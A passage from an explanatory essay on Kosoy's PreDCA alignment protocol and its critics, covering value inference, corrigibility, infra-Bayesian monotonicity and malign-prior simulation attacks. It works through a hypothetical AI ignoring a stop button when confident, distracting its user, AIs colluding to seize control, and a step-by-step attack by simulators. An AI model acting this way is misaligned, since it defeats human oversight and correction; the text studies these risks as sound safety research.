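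These descriptions differ in what evidence they let the AI use. Suppose that three weeks after the AI starts, Alice turns down a promotion because it would leave her less time for her brother. Under Soto's version, the AI has to ignore this. Under carado's version, which lets the AI extrapolate the user's actions into the future, her refusal could be evidence of what the earlier Alice would have done if offered the job. Kosoy's version also seems to allow this, because Alice still runs the same program. Soto's rule keeps the AI from learning from behaviour it has distorted, but it also discards most of what the AI will ever observe of Alice directly, so the AI has to reconstruct her earlier life from records and memories.

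The descriptions also differ on persuasion. Kosoy's "modification" clearly covers brain surgery, but it may not cover talking Alice into loving paperclips, since she could still be running the same program with a persuasive speech in her history. The AI's goal is still safe in this case because her utility function describes her whole policy, which already specifies how she would respond to every possible speech. Giving one of those speeches doesn't change the policy.

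The same point helps with a less obvious kind of influence, which comes through the user's predictions of the AI. This influence is possible even though carado places the user "causally outside of the AI's light-cone", where nothing the AI does can reach her. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* explains that physicalist agents use functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its program everywhere, including in other people's predictions of it. If Alice spent years studying the AI's design and changed her ambitions because of what she expected it to do, then its policy affected the earlier Alice. Her predictions are inputs to her policy, so they changed her state of mind at the moment she pressed the key without changing the policy itself. An AI that read her values from that moment alone would have some reason to be the kind of AI that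 makes people easy to please.

The cut-off removes the AI's motive to change what Alice wants, because its goal would stay the same, but it may still gain by changing what she does. Suppose the earlier Alice wanted to sell her house, and the AI arranges the sale, but she has since grown fond of the garden. If she might cancel the contract, an AI that serves the earlier Alice has a reason to distract her until the sale goes through. Only the earlier Alice's utility function can prevent this, for example because she cared about not being deceived or about being free to change her mind.

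### Values that change later

People's moral views change over a lifetime, and the AI doesn't automatically follow those changes. One condition Soto says PreDCA has to meet is that serving the values of people alive now must either leave room for moral development or lock in values we are content with.

Suppose Alice eats meat when she starts the AI and gives it up ten years later. She may always have cared about animals but not known how farms treated them, in which case the AI can act on her concern from the first day. Or she may always have wanted to live by whatever views she would reach after careful thought. Her original utility function then already accounts for the change. If her new view came from neither of these, the AI continues to serve the values she had when she started it, and her later wishes matter only as much as she cared about them then.

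If a good argument about animals moves the user, that could show that she wants to hold well-founded views, or that she is easily led, as when a display at eye level leads her to pick a blue mug. The AI would have to use her policy, which includes how she would respond to every argument, to tell these cases apart. A utility function that says "follow my considered views" takes extra bits to specify, so it must explain her behaviour enough better than a fixed list of likes and dislikes to justify the added complexity. No theorem shows that it will do so, even for a thoughtful person.

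### Deference

Kosoy names inherent "incorrigibility" as one of her main concerns about the protocol. A corrigible AI lets its operators correct it or switch it off, even when it believes they are mistaken. Once the AI in PreDCA is confident that it has found and sorted its precursors correctly, it defers to Alice only as much as her inferred utility function requires.

Suppose a plan is worth 10 to Alice if the AI has read her values correctly and −20 if it has misread them, and abandoning the plan is worth 0. She presses a stop button with a probability of 90% if the AI has misread her values and 10% if it hasn't. If the AI was 60% confident that it had read them correctly, her pressing the button lowers its confidence to about 14%. Continuing would then be worth about −16 on average, so the AI stops. If it was 99% confident, its confidence falls only to about 92%, and it continues despite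 the button press because the plan is still worth 7.5 on average.

If the AI's probabilities are accurate, ignoring Alice is the better choice. But an AI that has chosen the wrong user, or mistaken a habit for a value, may still be 99% confident, and that is when she most needs the button to work.

Kosoy replies that the concept of corrigibility is badly underspecified. She isn't sure the problem has a solution even "in the Book", Paul Erdős's imaginary volume of perfect proofs, and thinks the question itself might be confused. She adds that sufficiently powerful interpretability tools, which let engineers inspect what a system has learned, would reduce the concern, and that researchers should think about how to build them for this protocol.

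The point about tools is more useful. Alice can object to the AI ignoring the stop button without a general definition of corrigibility. If engineers could read the inferred utility function while the AI was still uncertain, they might catch an error in time. But they would have to recognize the error in a function that may describe everything a person cares about.

Kosoy's choice of goal also explains why deference has such a small role. Soto reports that she considers it easier to align an AI with a person's full values than to get it to do one narrow task, such as making an exact cellular copy of a strawberry and then nothing else. The AI can study people who hold human values, but it has no example of someone whose goal is to copy a strawberry and stop. carado sees an advantage in PreDCA's "ambitious" alignment, which allows the AI to change the world on a large scale instead of keeping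 it safe by keeping it weak. Such an AI can do far more damage than a weak one when it overrides a justified objection.

### The Hippocratic principle

Kosoy suggests combining PreDCA with a constraint she calls the Hippocratic principle. Under this principle, the AI shouldn't make the expected outcome, judged by the user's own beliefs, worse than if the user acted alone. This is meant to prevent catastrophic mistakes that the AI might make out of ignorance. Kosoy describes it as going from intent alignment, where an AI tries to do what the user wants, to impact alignment, where its actions turn out well.

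She worked out the principle for a setting in which the AI can always delegate, meaning that it hands the decision back to the user. The AI there chooses the policy π that maximizes

E<sub>υ∼ζ</sub>[E<sub>πμ<sub>υ</sub></sub>[U<sub>υ</sub>]],

subject to the Hippocratic principle. Here υ is a possible universe, drawn from the AI's prior ζ. The environment in that universe is μ<sub>υ</sub>, and U<sub>υ</sub> is the user's utility function there. The formula is therefore the average utility that the AI expects the user to get, given that it doesn't know which universe it is in or what she wants. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* treats the principle as an example of the precise requirements that Kosoy hopes to prove an algorithm meets, and describes a type of algorithm, "Hippocratic Timeline-Driven Learning", that would meet it.

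An AI that always delegates satisfies the principle but is useless. Kosoy's better strategy is quantilization. The user reports how likely she thinks the task is to succeed. The AI learns a model of how she would act, ranks her possible actions over a short period by the probability of success she would report, and picks at random from the top fraction φ. Some actions raise the report by corrupting it, for instance by misleading her or hacking the input channel. If an action drawn from her own policy would do this with probability ε, an action drawn from the top fraction φ does it with probability at most ε/φ, which is reached when every corrupting action is in the top fraction. If ε is one in a million and the AI picks from the best 1%, the risk is at most one in ten thousand.

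A reader pointed out that this limits the AI to things the user might have done herself. Kosoy agreed and called the limitation "the price of safety". She added that quantilization only proves that some strategy exists, and that a better one might use the assumption that the user is roughly rational.

It isn't obvious how to add this to PreDCA. Quantilization relies on reports that Alice types in, which is the kind of channel PreDCA avoids. The AI could infer her beliefs from her behaviour, as it infers her values, but it would need to know which beliefs to use. If it uses those she had before it started, the constraint won't account for anything that alarms her later. If it uses her current beliefs, it can meet the constraint by reassuring her, which again gives it an incentive to manipulate her. Kosoy's brief suggestion doesn't resolve this.

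### A ban on outcomes worse than nothing

The 2021 version of infra-Bayesian physicalism can't represent everything Alice might want, although we have assumed so far that the AI can. Under its monotonicity principle, running more programs never makes things worse. Formally, if α ⊆ α′, then L(y, α) ≤ L(y, α′), where a smaller α means that the physical world determines more facts about programs. An empty universe is therefore the worst outcome, and adding a separate world never does harm, whatever happens in it. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst outcome and an extra copy of itself is never bad.

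Kosoy illustrates the principle with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. The universe can run its program on one of these inputs, on both, or on neither. The principle requires

- L(neither) ≥ L(red) and L(neither) ≥ L(green)
- L(red) ≥ L(both) and L(green) ≥ L(both).

The agent may prefer either colour, but it must rank "neither" last and "both" first, apart from ties.

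Many people's preferences break these rules. Someone may prefer death to years of torture, or decide not to have a child whose life would be short and full of pain. Suppose the red room is a torture chamber. The middle column of the table gives losses Alice might assign, and the last column gives the losses the AI would act on.

| What the universe runs | Loss by Alice's values | Loss the AI acts on |
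|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 10 |
| Red only | 10 | 10 |
| Green only | 0 | 6 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

The last column follows from a theorem by Kosoy and Appel. The original bridge transform can never rule out that further programs are running, and the AI plans for the worst case. The AI therefore gives each outcome the highest loss among that outcome and all those in which more programs run. As a result, it assigns the same loss to torture as to an empty universe, and the same loss to the green room alone as to the green room with a torture chamber added. It has no reason to torture anyone, but it would allow torture in exchange for any benefit, however small.

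*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity* describes a case like this. An agent can get a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing him for a hundred years. Planning for the worst, the agent assumes that the parts of the universe it can't see, such as the insides of quarks, already contain a vast number of exact copies of this torture. If the badness of identical copies grows more slowly than their number, one more makes almost no difference. For example, if badness grows as the square root of the number of copies and there are already 10<sup>20</sup>, the next one adds about 0.00000000005 units. The agent doesn't assume that the quarks contain copies of the ice cream, because that would be good news, so the ice cream counts in full and the agent accepts the deal.

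The post concludes that, given this assumption about copies, the problem comes from infra-Bayesianism itself and not only from physicalism. A reply, evidently by Kosoy, counters that the argument also needs Knightian uncertainty broad enough to allow anything to be simulated somewhere. Physicalism includes such uncertainty because this gives hypotheses natural mathematical properties when the AI adds detail to its picture of the world. The reply conjectures that these properties matter for learning, but concedes that nobody knows whether they are necessary.

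Dropping the assumption about copies would avoid the ice cream problem, but physicalism depends on an extreme form of that assumption, since it tracks only whether a program runs. A commenter on the post suggested changing the worst case instead, so that the agent would expect unknown influences to push the world towards a random wasteland, with utility zero, rather than a hell. The commenter argued that this is more realistic, because somebody has to design a hell, and random damage would usually improve it. The commenter didn't work out how the change would affect the theory's proofs.

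### How much harm the principle would do

Kosoy and Appel considered an AI that acts on a monotone version of its user's loss function. They expected the result to be close to the best possible in all probable scenarios. If the AI had to choose between an empty universe and one worse than empty, it would choose wrongly, but they argued that something must already have gone terribly wrong for those to be the only options. The AI might also create several disconnected worlds, some good and some bad, though they saw little reason for it to do so.

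They did find one such reason, which arises when an AI serves more than one user. An AI with two users might look for a compromise by creating a separate world for each. If Alice's world contained things that her colleague would consider atrocities, the AI would not count them against the plan. Kosoy and Appel concluded that the principle might not cause egregious misalignment, but that this needed more careful analysis.

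A related defence is that resources used to create suffering could have produced something good, so an AI that wants good outcomes has little reason to create suffering. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity* strongly opposes this kind of reasoning. It can fail when suffering is a means to something the agent wants, as in the ice cream case. For example, an AI might run detailed simulations of miserable people because their answers are useful for its plans. The reply under the post adds that nobody should build a sovereign AI (one that acts on its own judgement without human control) on the first philosophical assumptions that come to mind.

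### Kosoy's possible answers

When a reader asked how the theory could model people, who can easily imagine outcomes worse than death, Kosoy said she didn't know. She listed possibilities, roughly from boring to weird. The framework might be wrong, or it might need an extension that removes the principle. The extensions she could see at the time looked uglier, and she couldn't tell whether they would break something important.

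People might also not be physicalist agents. Humans could evolve without being physicalist agents, and scientists took centuries to stop giving human minds a special place in the universe. This is plausible, but it creates a different problem, because the AI in PreDCA has to describe Alice's values in physicalist terms, and if they don't fit, it will find the closest function that does. Kosoy went further and suggested that people who thought for long enough might become convinced that a simulator or deity exists, and be right to do so by their own standards.

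Another answer is that the universe is effectively finite, so running bad programs leaves less room for good ones. Even an agent that assigns only positive values would therefore avoid the bad ones. This is the argument from wasted resources again, and it doesn't help when the bad program takes up little room or is useful.

In the strangest answers, people are confused about hell. Perhaps people in hell have no experiences. Or perhaps only a person's best-off future copy matters to her, and there is always a "dead copy" that her experience passes into when life becomes worse than death. Kosoy and Appel similarly suggested that nobody can be certain what follows death. If so, a preference for death over torture might reflect a belief that death isn't the end.

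That suggestion would be dangerous in PreDCA. If the AI interprets Alice's refusal of a life in agony as a belief about the afterlife, it will treat the refusal as a factual judgment that it may be able to correct. It could then keep her alive in agony because it concludes that she would have wanted this if she had known the facts.

### Versions without the principle

Kosoy and Appel considered a simple fix in 2021. The bridge transform allows many descriptions of which programs the universe runs, and the fix would keep only those with as few running programs as the evidence permits. They rejected it because it breaks the rules for adding detail to a hypothesis, which they expected to damage learning.

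The conservative bridge transform uses the same idea. Ogren published it in April 2025 in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* and credits the mathematics to Kosoy. It starts with the original transform and keeps only the weightings that no change could turn into a description with fewer programs running. It then adds the results of swapping the true outputs for others that the physical facts leave open. Finally, it adds mixtures and smaller versions so that the result is a proper set of weightings. For the unplugged lamp, it keeps α = {0, 1} and drops α = {0}.

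Ogren defines a computationalist hypothesis as a belief about outputs and manifest facts that meets conditions much like the two that define the bridge transform. An AI with such a belief can't know that 7 × 9 = 63 unless something in the universe computes it. The conservative transform can produce every hypothesis of this kind, including those in which particular programs don't run. The AI can then use Alice's own losses from the table, 5 for an empty universe and 10 for the torture chamber. It can also care about all of a person's copies, whereas in the 2021 article's examples, a selfish agent cared only about the best-off one.

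The drawback that Kosoy and Appel predicted remains, since a more precise belief can still bring in possibilities that a vaguer one excluded. Ogren considers the monotonicity problem resolved and the missing theory of learning the biggest remaining gap. That assessment is fair for representing Alice's values. But Kosoy and Appel originally rejected the idea over whether an AI with such values can still learn, and no proof has yet settled that question.

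The reply about the ice cream case mentions another approach, "transcartesian agents", which treat the user's viewpoint as special but not the AI's own. This lets the AI score the user's experiences directly, without the restriction.

An AI that is careful not to simulate people in pain might also avoid useful calculations, and so fail to learn. Ogren suggests that the AI may need to accept a small risk of simulating such people, for example by not caring what runs on one trusted computer. The AI would then not care about anyone it simulated on that computer, however much Alice would have minded.

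## Keeping out hypotheses planted by hostile simulators

The AI learns Alice's values through its hypotheses about the world, so anyone who can influence which hypotheses it believes may be able to change whose values it serves. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has described how agents in another universe could do this without physical contact with ours. Kosoy told Filan that the idea seems absurd at first but becomes more convincing the more she thinks about it.

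### How the attack would work

A cartesian AI gives a starting weight to every program that could be generating its observations, with shorter programs getting more. Researchers call these weights the Solomonoff prior. The attack has five steps.

1. Some of the short programs describe universes with simple laws, and intelligent agents arise in some of those universes. As Mark Xu explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, each program must also specify an output channel, the part of its universe that the AI's observations come from. In the Game of Life, a cellular automaton, this could be one cell sampled at a fixed frequency.

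2. The agents work out that a powerful AI like Alice's might exist somewhere. They simulate her office and write what the AI's camera would show into a part of their universe that is easy to describe. Kosoy's example is their equivalent of electron spins.

3. The AI compares two explanations of what it sees. One is the real office, together with long bridge rules that say where the camera is. The other is the simulators' universe, together with a rule for reading their output. If the second takes fewer bits, the AI starts out believing it more.

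4. The simulators copy the real world faithfully until a moment of their choosing. Until then both hypotheses predict the same observations, so nothing the AI sees can change their relative weight.

5. The simulation then departs from reality. In it, something wonderful happens if the AI replaces itself with a program the simulators have chosen, and something terrible happens if it doesn't. The AI makes the replacement. Nothing wonderful follows in the real world, which refutes the simulation hypothesis, but the AI that could have learned from this no longer exists.

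Even a small saving in length gives a simulation hypothesis a large advantage. If it is 20 bits shorter than the true hypothesis, it starts with 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times the true hypothesis's weight. Normally, 20 observations that were each twice as likely under the true hypothesis would cancel this advantage, but the fourth step means the AI never gets such observations. Kosoy's example uses a saving of 100 bits.

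Filan mentioned a variant in which the simulated world punishes any departure from a prescribed policy. The AI never departs from the policy, so it never learns that the punishment wouldn't have happened. Kosoy agreed that no observation can refute a prediction about an action the AI doesn't take. She said that limiting the AI to forecasts wouldn't help either, because the simulators could make it issue a forecast with irreversible consequences.

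### Doubts about the threat

No computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that agents inside a computable universe therefore can't use the prior, or simulate anyone else who uses it. This is true of the exact prior, but Alice's AI has to run on an actual computer, and a simulator with enough computing power could run the same program. Other sceptics argue that influencing the AI might take more computation than it is worth to the simulators, because they would have to search through many possible universes for AIs that are about to make momentous decisions.

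Another objection is that if the simulation hypothesis is in fact more probable, the AI is right to believe it and there has been no attack. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes how a doubter partly gave up this view after conversations with Kosoy and others. The Solomonoff prior ignores the fact that anything reasoning about our universe is also part of it, so an AI using this prior doesn't expect to be "running on a computer". The AI's confidence in the simulation may therefore reflect a defect in its prior, which physicalism corrects by treating the AI as part of the world.

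### What physicalism removes

The table breaks down a 20-bit advantage for the simulation. The lengths, in bits, are invented.

| Part of the description | Real world | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 300 | 295 |
| Where the AI's camera is and how to read it | 400 | none |
| Where the simulators write their output | none | 50 |
| Which of their many simulations to read | none | 335 |
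| Total | 700 | 680 |

A physicalist hypothesis needs only the first row, because the AI locates itself by searching for its own code. This reduces the simulation's advantage from 20 bits to 5, or from a factor of about a million to a factor of 32.

The simulators also can't gain by running the AI's code on every history they can think of. Kosoy and Appel note that a hypothesis with too many copies of the AI usually has little influence on the AI's policy. If almost everything happens to some copy regardless of what the AI does, the AI's choice hardly affects the loss.

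Physicalism doesn't remove any difference in length between the simulators' laws and ours. If theirs were 20 bits shorter, the simulation would again start out a million times more probable. Kosoy and Appel accept that attacks remain possible. They claim only that malign hypotheses would no longer be overwhelmingly likely, which should allow what they call "consensus" algorithms to work. Such an algorithm could act only when the action looks good under every hypothesis with enough weight. If the true hypothesis has 1/32 of the leading hypothesis's weight, the AI can include it by checking every hypothesis with at least 1/100 of that weight. If the true hypothesis has only a millionth, the AI would have to check so many unlikely hypotheses that almost any action would look bad under some of them. And an efficient algorithm may use a single hypothesis most of the time, so it would have no others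 to check.

The threat may not depend on the Solomonoff prior. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* contends that the prior contributes little to Christiano's argument and that a more general argument can replace it. If so, an AI could come to believe that it lives in a simulation for reasons unrelated to bridge rules, and removing those rules would not be enough to prevent this.

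Kosoy also told Filan that some cartesian agents might discover physicalism by themselves, as one hypothesis among others. AIXI can't do this, because a physicalist hypothesis refers to the agent's source code and AIXI's would be infinitely long. An agent with access to a computer that can run a short version of its own code might be able to. She said she was still a little confused about this possibility.

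Kosoy concluded that physicalism is counterproductive in most protocols and that one needs something like PreDCA, in which the AI learns a person's values. She argues that a physicalist AI built to make accurate forecasts would have a reason to take over the world and then run its own code on inputs that show it forecasting perfectly. She sees a similar problem with debate, in which two AIs argue against each other. Under the monotonicity principle, two AIs can't have exactly opposite goals, so they would do better to seize control together and run each debater's code on the input "I won the debate". Versions of the theory without the monotonicity principle may avoid the problem with debate, but they don't obviously avoid the one with forecasts.

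### When the simulator passes for the user

In PreDCA, a simulator may not need threats or bribes. In the simulated office, the AI would find Alice at the keyboard as usual, but it would also find the agent running the simulation. That agent passes the precursor test because it could have prevented the AI's code from running there by leaving the simulation off.

The simulator may also seem closer to the AI than Alice is. It can read everything the AI prints and control everything the AI sees. It can pause the simulation, think for a year, and respond before the AI's clock advances by a millisecond. Since the AI measures closeness by its own clock, it could select the simulator as its user and adopt the simulator's utility function.

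How much this affects the AI's actions depends on the weight of the simulation hypothesis. If it is favoured 32 to 1 over the true hypothesis, and there are no others, it has 97% of the weight. If the AI chooses its policy by a vote among hypotheses, the simulator's preferred policy then wins outright.

### Discarding the hypothesis

Kosoy's 2022 protocol filters out any hypothesis with a malign precursor, even if the AI believes it. The AI could think it is 97% likely to be in a hostile simulation and still ignore that hypothesis when choosing what to do.

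The classifier could miss a simulator. Suppose malign hypotheses start with 32 times the weight of the true one, and the classifier misses 1% of them by weight. Those it misses have 0.32 times the weight of the true hypothesis, or about 24% of the total left after filtering. If malign hypotheses started with a million times the weight of the true one, the same classifier would leave them with 99.99% of the total. Catching most malign hypotheses, as Kosoy requires, is enough only if those missed have little weight compared with the true hypothesis. The filter therefore depends on physicalism having already reduced the simulators' advantage.

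A simulator that knows about the filter might try to get past it by handing control to an agent with human-level intelligence that shares its goals. This wouldn't work if the classifier could recognize the original simulator, which is still a precursor because it could have refused to start the project. But if the simulators are much like humans, the AI may find no reason to reject the hypothesis.

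The opposite error is to discard the true hypothesis. This happens if the classifier wrongly labels even one precursor as malign, and the roughly hundred billion people who have ever lived all count as precursors. If it misclassified one person in a billion, it would produce about a hundred false alarms. Engineers could require stronger evidence before the AI classifies anyone as malign, but then it would miss more simulators. They could also apply the filter only to agents that interact closely with the AI, but a simulator might set everything up in advance and then avoid close interaction. Once the AI has discarded the true hypothesis, it must act on those that remain, and further observations won't bring the true one back.

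The filter would also discard the true hypothesis if Alice really lived in a malign simulation. A participant in an earlier debate about these attacks argued that we would then have worse problems than AI risk, since the simulators would probably shut down the simulation once they had what they wanted from the AI.

### Agreement between the AI and its user

Kosoy has also suggested that PreDCA might be safe without any filter for malign hypotheses. She conjectures that Alice and the AI would come to hold similar beliefs about the world, so no simulator could convince the AI of something that Alice had no reason to believe.

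The model for this is a theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976. If two people start with the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. "Common knowledge" means that each person knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* identifies four assumptions that the proof uses but the usual statement leaves out. One is that it is common knowledge that both people update by conditionalization, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence.

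Aumann's theorem doesn't help a cartesian AI, because the AI's prior is about its own observations and Alice's is about hers. The two priors can be formally identical and still disagree about the world. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy points out that the more influential of two cartesian agents has more reason to think somebody is simulating it. Even if both believe they are in a simulation, each will imagine simulators interested in its own viewpoint.

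In 2022 Kosoy conjectured that two physicalist agents would converge to similar beliefs under the following conditions:

1. They share the same physical universe.
2. They have a close causal relationship, so that each can see what the other sees.
3. Neither has a privileged location in the universe.
4. They start from similar or compatible priors.
5. They have similar utility functions, though the theorem may not need this.

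The informal argument is that physicalist hypotheses contain no bridge rules, so a difference in viewpoint doesn't by itself lead to different probabilities. A simulator that wants to deceive an AI whose camera points at Alice also has to simulate Alice. If she is a physicalist, she expects to experience whatever any running copy of her program experiences, even a copy made only to deceive her AI. She then has about as much reason as the AI to believe that she is in the simulation.

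If the conjecture is true, the AI may still believe in a simulation, but only when Alice ought to believe in it too. Kosoy argues that every hypothesis the AI settles on would then contain Alice, in the causal relationship that marks her as the user. She doesn't support this last step well enough, because the hypothesis also contains the simulator, which could be closer to the AI than Alice is even if Alice and the AI agree about the world. The 2023 rule that discards hypotheses with several users might help, because the AI would reject a simulation in which both Alice and the simulator qualified as users.

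Another weakness is that an attacker only has to deceive the AI until it does something irreversible. The argument concerns a simulation detailed enough to deceive the AI indefinitely, and a convergence theorem describes what the AI will eventually believe.

The simulator may also need only a rough copy of Alice that wouldn't count as her program, in which case Alice would have no reason to expect to find herself in the simulation. Kosoy replies that it is unclear whether a rough copy could work, because the AI would have to be unable to tell the simulation from reality. If a rough copy could work, Kosoy would let the agent detector accept rough copies as well. But a rough copy leaves out some of what determines Alice's values, and the simulator would choose what replaces it. An AI that accepted the copy as its user might then serve values that resemble Alice's only in the situations the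 AI has observed.

Alice might not be a physicalist either. If she gives her own viewpoint a special place, she has no reason to expect to experience a simulation made for the AI's sake, and the argument fails. Kosoy also expects Alice's prior to differ from the AI's, perhaps by about as much as two simplicity priors based on different programming languages. This difference wouldn't matter if the AI could recover from every mistake. Some mistakes are permanent, so Kosoy says it does matter, "but perhaps not critically". She adds that the protocol may have to make more use of the prior it infers for Alice.

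The fifth condition could make the argument circular. The AI gets its utility function from whoever its hypotheses identify as the user. If the theorem requires the AI and Alice to have similar utility functions, it assumes the result it is meant to guarantee, which is that the AI ends up with Alice's values. Kosoy acknowledges that this might make the theorem vacuous.

Kosoy hopes that the circle might resolve favourably, as it does for programs called FairBots. These play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. A FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, a statement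 has a proof if one can prove that having a proof would make it true. A proof that both cooperate therefore exists, and the FairBots act on it. Kosoy offers this only as a loose analogy, and applying it to PreDCA would require showing that a proof of "the AI shares Alice's values" would likewise make that statement true.

The 2023 version, which Kosoy calls the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, doesn't mention utility functions. According to the conjecture, two physicalist agents in the same universe will converge to similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. Kosoy doesn't explain why the fifth condition is unnecessary. In a footnote she adds that the physicalist theory has no real update rule, so beliefs after an observation are not well defined in general. The two agents would have to agree in how they behave. Aumann's proof relies on both people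 updating by conditionalization, so a physicalist version can't simply copy it.

An informal argument supports the agreement conjecture, but nobody seems to have published a proof or a refutation. Kosoy's later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists new results on quantum mechanics, decision problems and computing time, but no agreement theorem. Kosoy's more recent posts include work on online learning, where a learner makes a series of predictions.

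### Could unintended goals arise somewhere else?

Kosoy also relies on these defences to solve inner alignment, the problem of keeping a learning system from developing an internal agent with other goals. Researchers call such an agent a mesa-optimizer. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she says that, as far as she can tell, hers is the only protocol with "a story for robust inner alignment".

The AI learns hypotheses about the world and then calculates a policy from them. Kosoy suspects that the calculation can't produce a mesa-optimizer because it involves no learning, so any mesa-optimizer would have to come from a hypothesis. A plausible physicalist hypothesis that contains one would look like a malign simulation hypothesis, and either the filter or the agreement theorem should deal with it.

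Learning and calculation are not always separate. Many AI systems learn a value function, which estimates how good each situation is, and use it to choose actions. Kosoy says to treat the value function in such a system as part of the hypothesis. But a value function may be just a neural network that produces scores. It doesn't describe a universe with a past, so it isn't clear how the AI would search it for precursors.

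Soto raised a different objection in a comment to Kosoy. Updating beliefs by checking every possible hypothesis is too simple a procedure to hide an agent, but a realistic AI would need shortcuts, and a mesa-optimizer could arise partly or wholly within them. It could then influence which hypotheses the AI adopts without appearing in any of them. For example, the AI might have two models of Alice that fit the evidence equally well, one of which gives slightly too little weight to her dislike of being deceived. A mesa-optimizer in the update procedure could consistently favour that model. Soto doubted that the agreement theorem would prevent this, because an AI's model of a person will always contain some errors for an optimizer to exploit.

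Kosoy replied that the AI would use an algorithm that converges to the correct hypothesis with high probability, rather than a collection of ever-improving shortcuts. This convergence would be a mathematical fact, "if not proved then at least conjectured". She gave two examples of existing guarantees. Support vector machines, a standard method for sorting data into classes, converge to the best hypothesis of the kind they can represent. Some reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from rewards, converge to the correct hypothesis in small environments if the truth is among the hypotheses they consider. She hoped that a future agreement theorem would rule out undesirable hypotheses completely. Soto said he had misunderstood the role of mathematical guarantees in the protocol, and accepted the answer.

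The reply works if the guarantee exists. A theorem that the procedure converges to the true hypothesis would hold whatever happens inside the procedure, so a mesa-optimizer there couldn't keep the AI away from the truth for ever. If convergence is only a conjecture, the claim that no mesa-optimizer can take control is also a conjecture. But Kosoy's examples are much easier than the problem PreDCA has to solve. PreDCA's algorithm would have to run on real hardware and converge over hypotheses about the whole physical universe before the AI made an irreversible mistake. A later section describes the progress towards such guarantees. Engineers would also have to build this algorithm rather than a more capable one without the guarantee.

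Attacks could also come through the AI's own computer, because running a program can have side effects on the machine. Kosoy argues that the filter helps if such an attack requires the AI to choose to run a harmful program, since the AI will have discarded the malign hypotheses that would lead it to do so. She also hopes to give the AI a prior under which most programs are harmless but some might not be, so that it is willing to run programs but still cautious. Better security would make this balance easier to find.

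## The 2023 revision and what must be proved before it could work

The protocol still lacks several parts, including the convergence guarantee that Kosoy appealed to in her reply to Soto. She described the whole protocol as informal when she revised it in 2023. In that revision, she renamed it Physicalist Superimitation and explained more clearly what the AI should do with the policy it infers.

### What superimitation means

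A superimitator receives the policy of another agent, which Kosoy calls the original, and pursues the original's goals significantly better than the original does. If Alice plays chess, an AI that copied her would repeat her blunders. Most research on inferring goals from behaviour aims for an AI that would play as well as she does, or better only because it makes fewer slips. A superimitator would win games that Alice would lose even at her best.

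Kosoy considered three sources for the extra skill. One is a larger set of actions and observations than Alice has. Everything the AI can do or see then corresponds to something Alice could do or see, and the AI scores its own experience as she would score hers. But such an AI could score well by having experiences that correspond to Alice enjoying herself, while Alice herself gets nothing.

Another option is to let the AI work alongside Alice, watching what she sees and does, and score the result by her utility function. If that function covers only her observations, the AI scores highest by surrounding her with a pleasant illusion. It is also unclear how the AI could watch everything she sees and does.

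A utility function about the world might solve the problem of illusions. Kosoy was still disappointed with both ideas, because the AI's only advantage would be having more ways to observe and act. She prefers to give it more computing power. In her model of metacognitive agents, running a program is an action, so the AI can have faster hardware than the original, or run programs that the original can't. If Alice examines fifty positions before each move and the AI examines a million, the AI can play better than she does with the same board and pieces.

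This might also help with another problem, which is that an AI can recover an agent's goal almost exactly only if the agent's performance leaves little room for improvement. Kosoy suggests studying what happens when the original and the imitator both approach unlimited computing power, but at different speeds. The AI might then learn the goal more and more accurately while staying ahead of the agent. Nobody has proved this, even for cartesian agents, where Kosoy thinks the research should start.

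### What changed from 2022

| Part of the protocol | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring agency | Chance that a random policy does as well | Length of the shortest policy that does as well (ADAM) |
| Finding the user | Precursor test, then a classifier and a measure of closeness | A tight causal loop with the AI early in its history |
| Malign hypotheses | The classifier rejects them | The AI rejects hypotheses with several users or none, and the agreement conjecture covers the rest |
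| Whose values count | All human precursors at first, later one user | One user |
| Combining hypotheses | A sum of normalized utilities, or a vote | Expected utility, with bargaining as an option |
| Date of the values | Before the AI starts | Before the AI begins to influence the user |

The revision's largest omission is the precursor test, which was mainly meant to stop the AI from creating its own user. The causal loop now has to prevent this. A robot that the AI builds a year after it starts running can't have exchanged messages with the AI during the AI's first minutes, so it can't qualify as the user. This protection depends on how long the "early" period lasts, because an AI that could launch another agent within that period might still choose its own user.

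The AI would also infer each possible user's beliefs, then apply Nash's bargaining rule to all the possible users. If they reached no deal, the AI would fall back on the policy it would otherwise have chosen. Kosoy proposed the bargaining because simply maximizing expected utility does nothing to encourage acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who can't communicate but can predict each other.

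Suppose Alice is the user under one hypothesis and Boris under another, and each thinks the two hypotheses equally likely. In Alice's world, a certain action leaves her 1 unit worse off and Boris 5 units better off, because he cares about what happens there too. In Boris's world, a similar action leaves him 1 unit worse off and her 5 units better off. An AI that serves only the user in its own world takes neither action. If an AI would take the action in either world, each person expects to gain half of 5 − 1, or 2 units, so the product of their gains rises from 0 to 4.

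The same step could help an attacker. If a malign simulation survives with the simulator as its only user, the simulator takes part in the bargaining, and the AI may make concessions to it in the real world.

Kosoy stresses that these steps define what the AI should optimize, not the algorithm it would use. Similarly, perfect play in chess means searching every continuation, but a program can play superbly without doing so. Nobody yet knows which feasible algorithm would approximate superimitation.

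She has since renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism and the protocol Computational Superimitation. She thought "physicalism" was a poor label for a theory in which physics has meaning only when combined with beliefs about computations.

### A test for success

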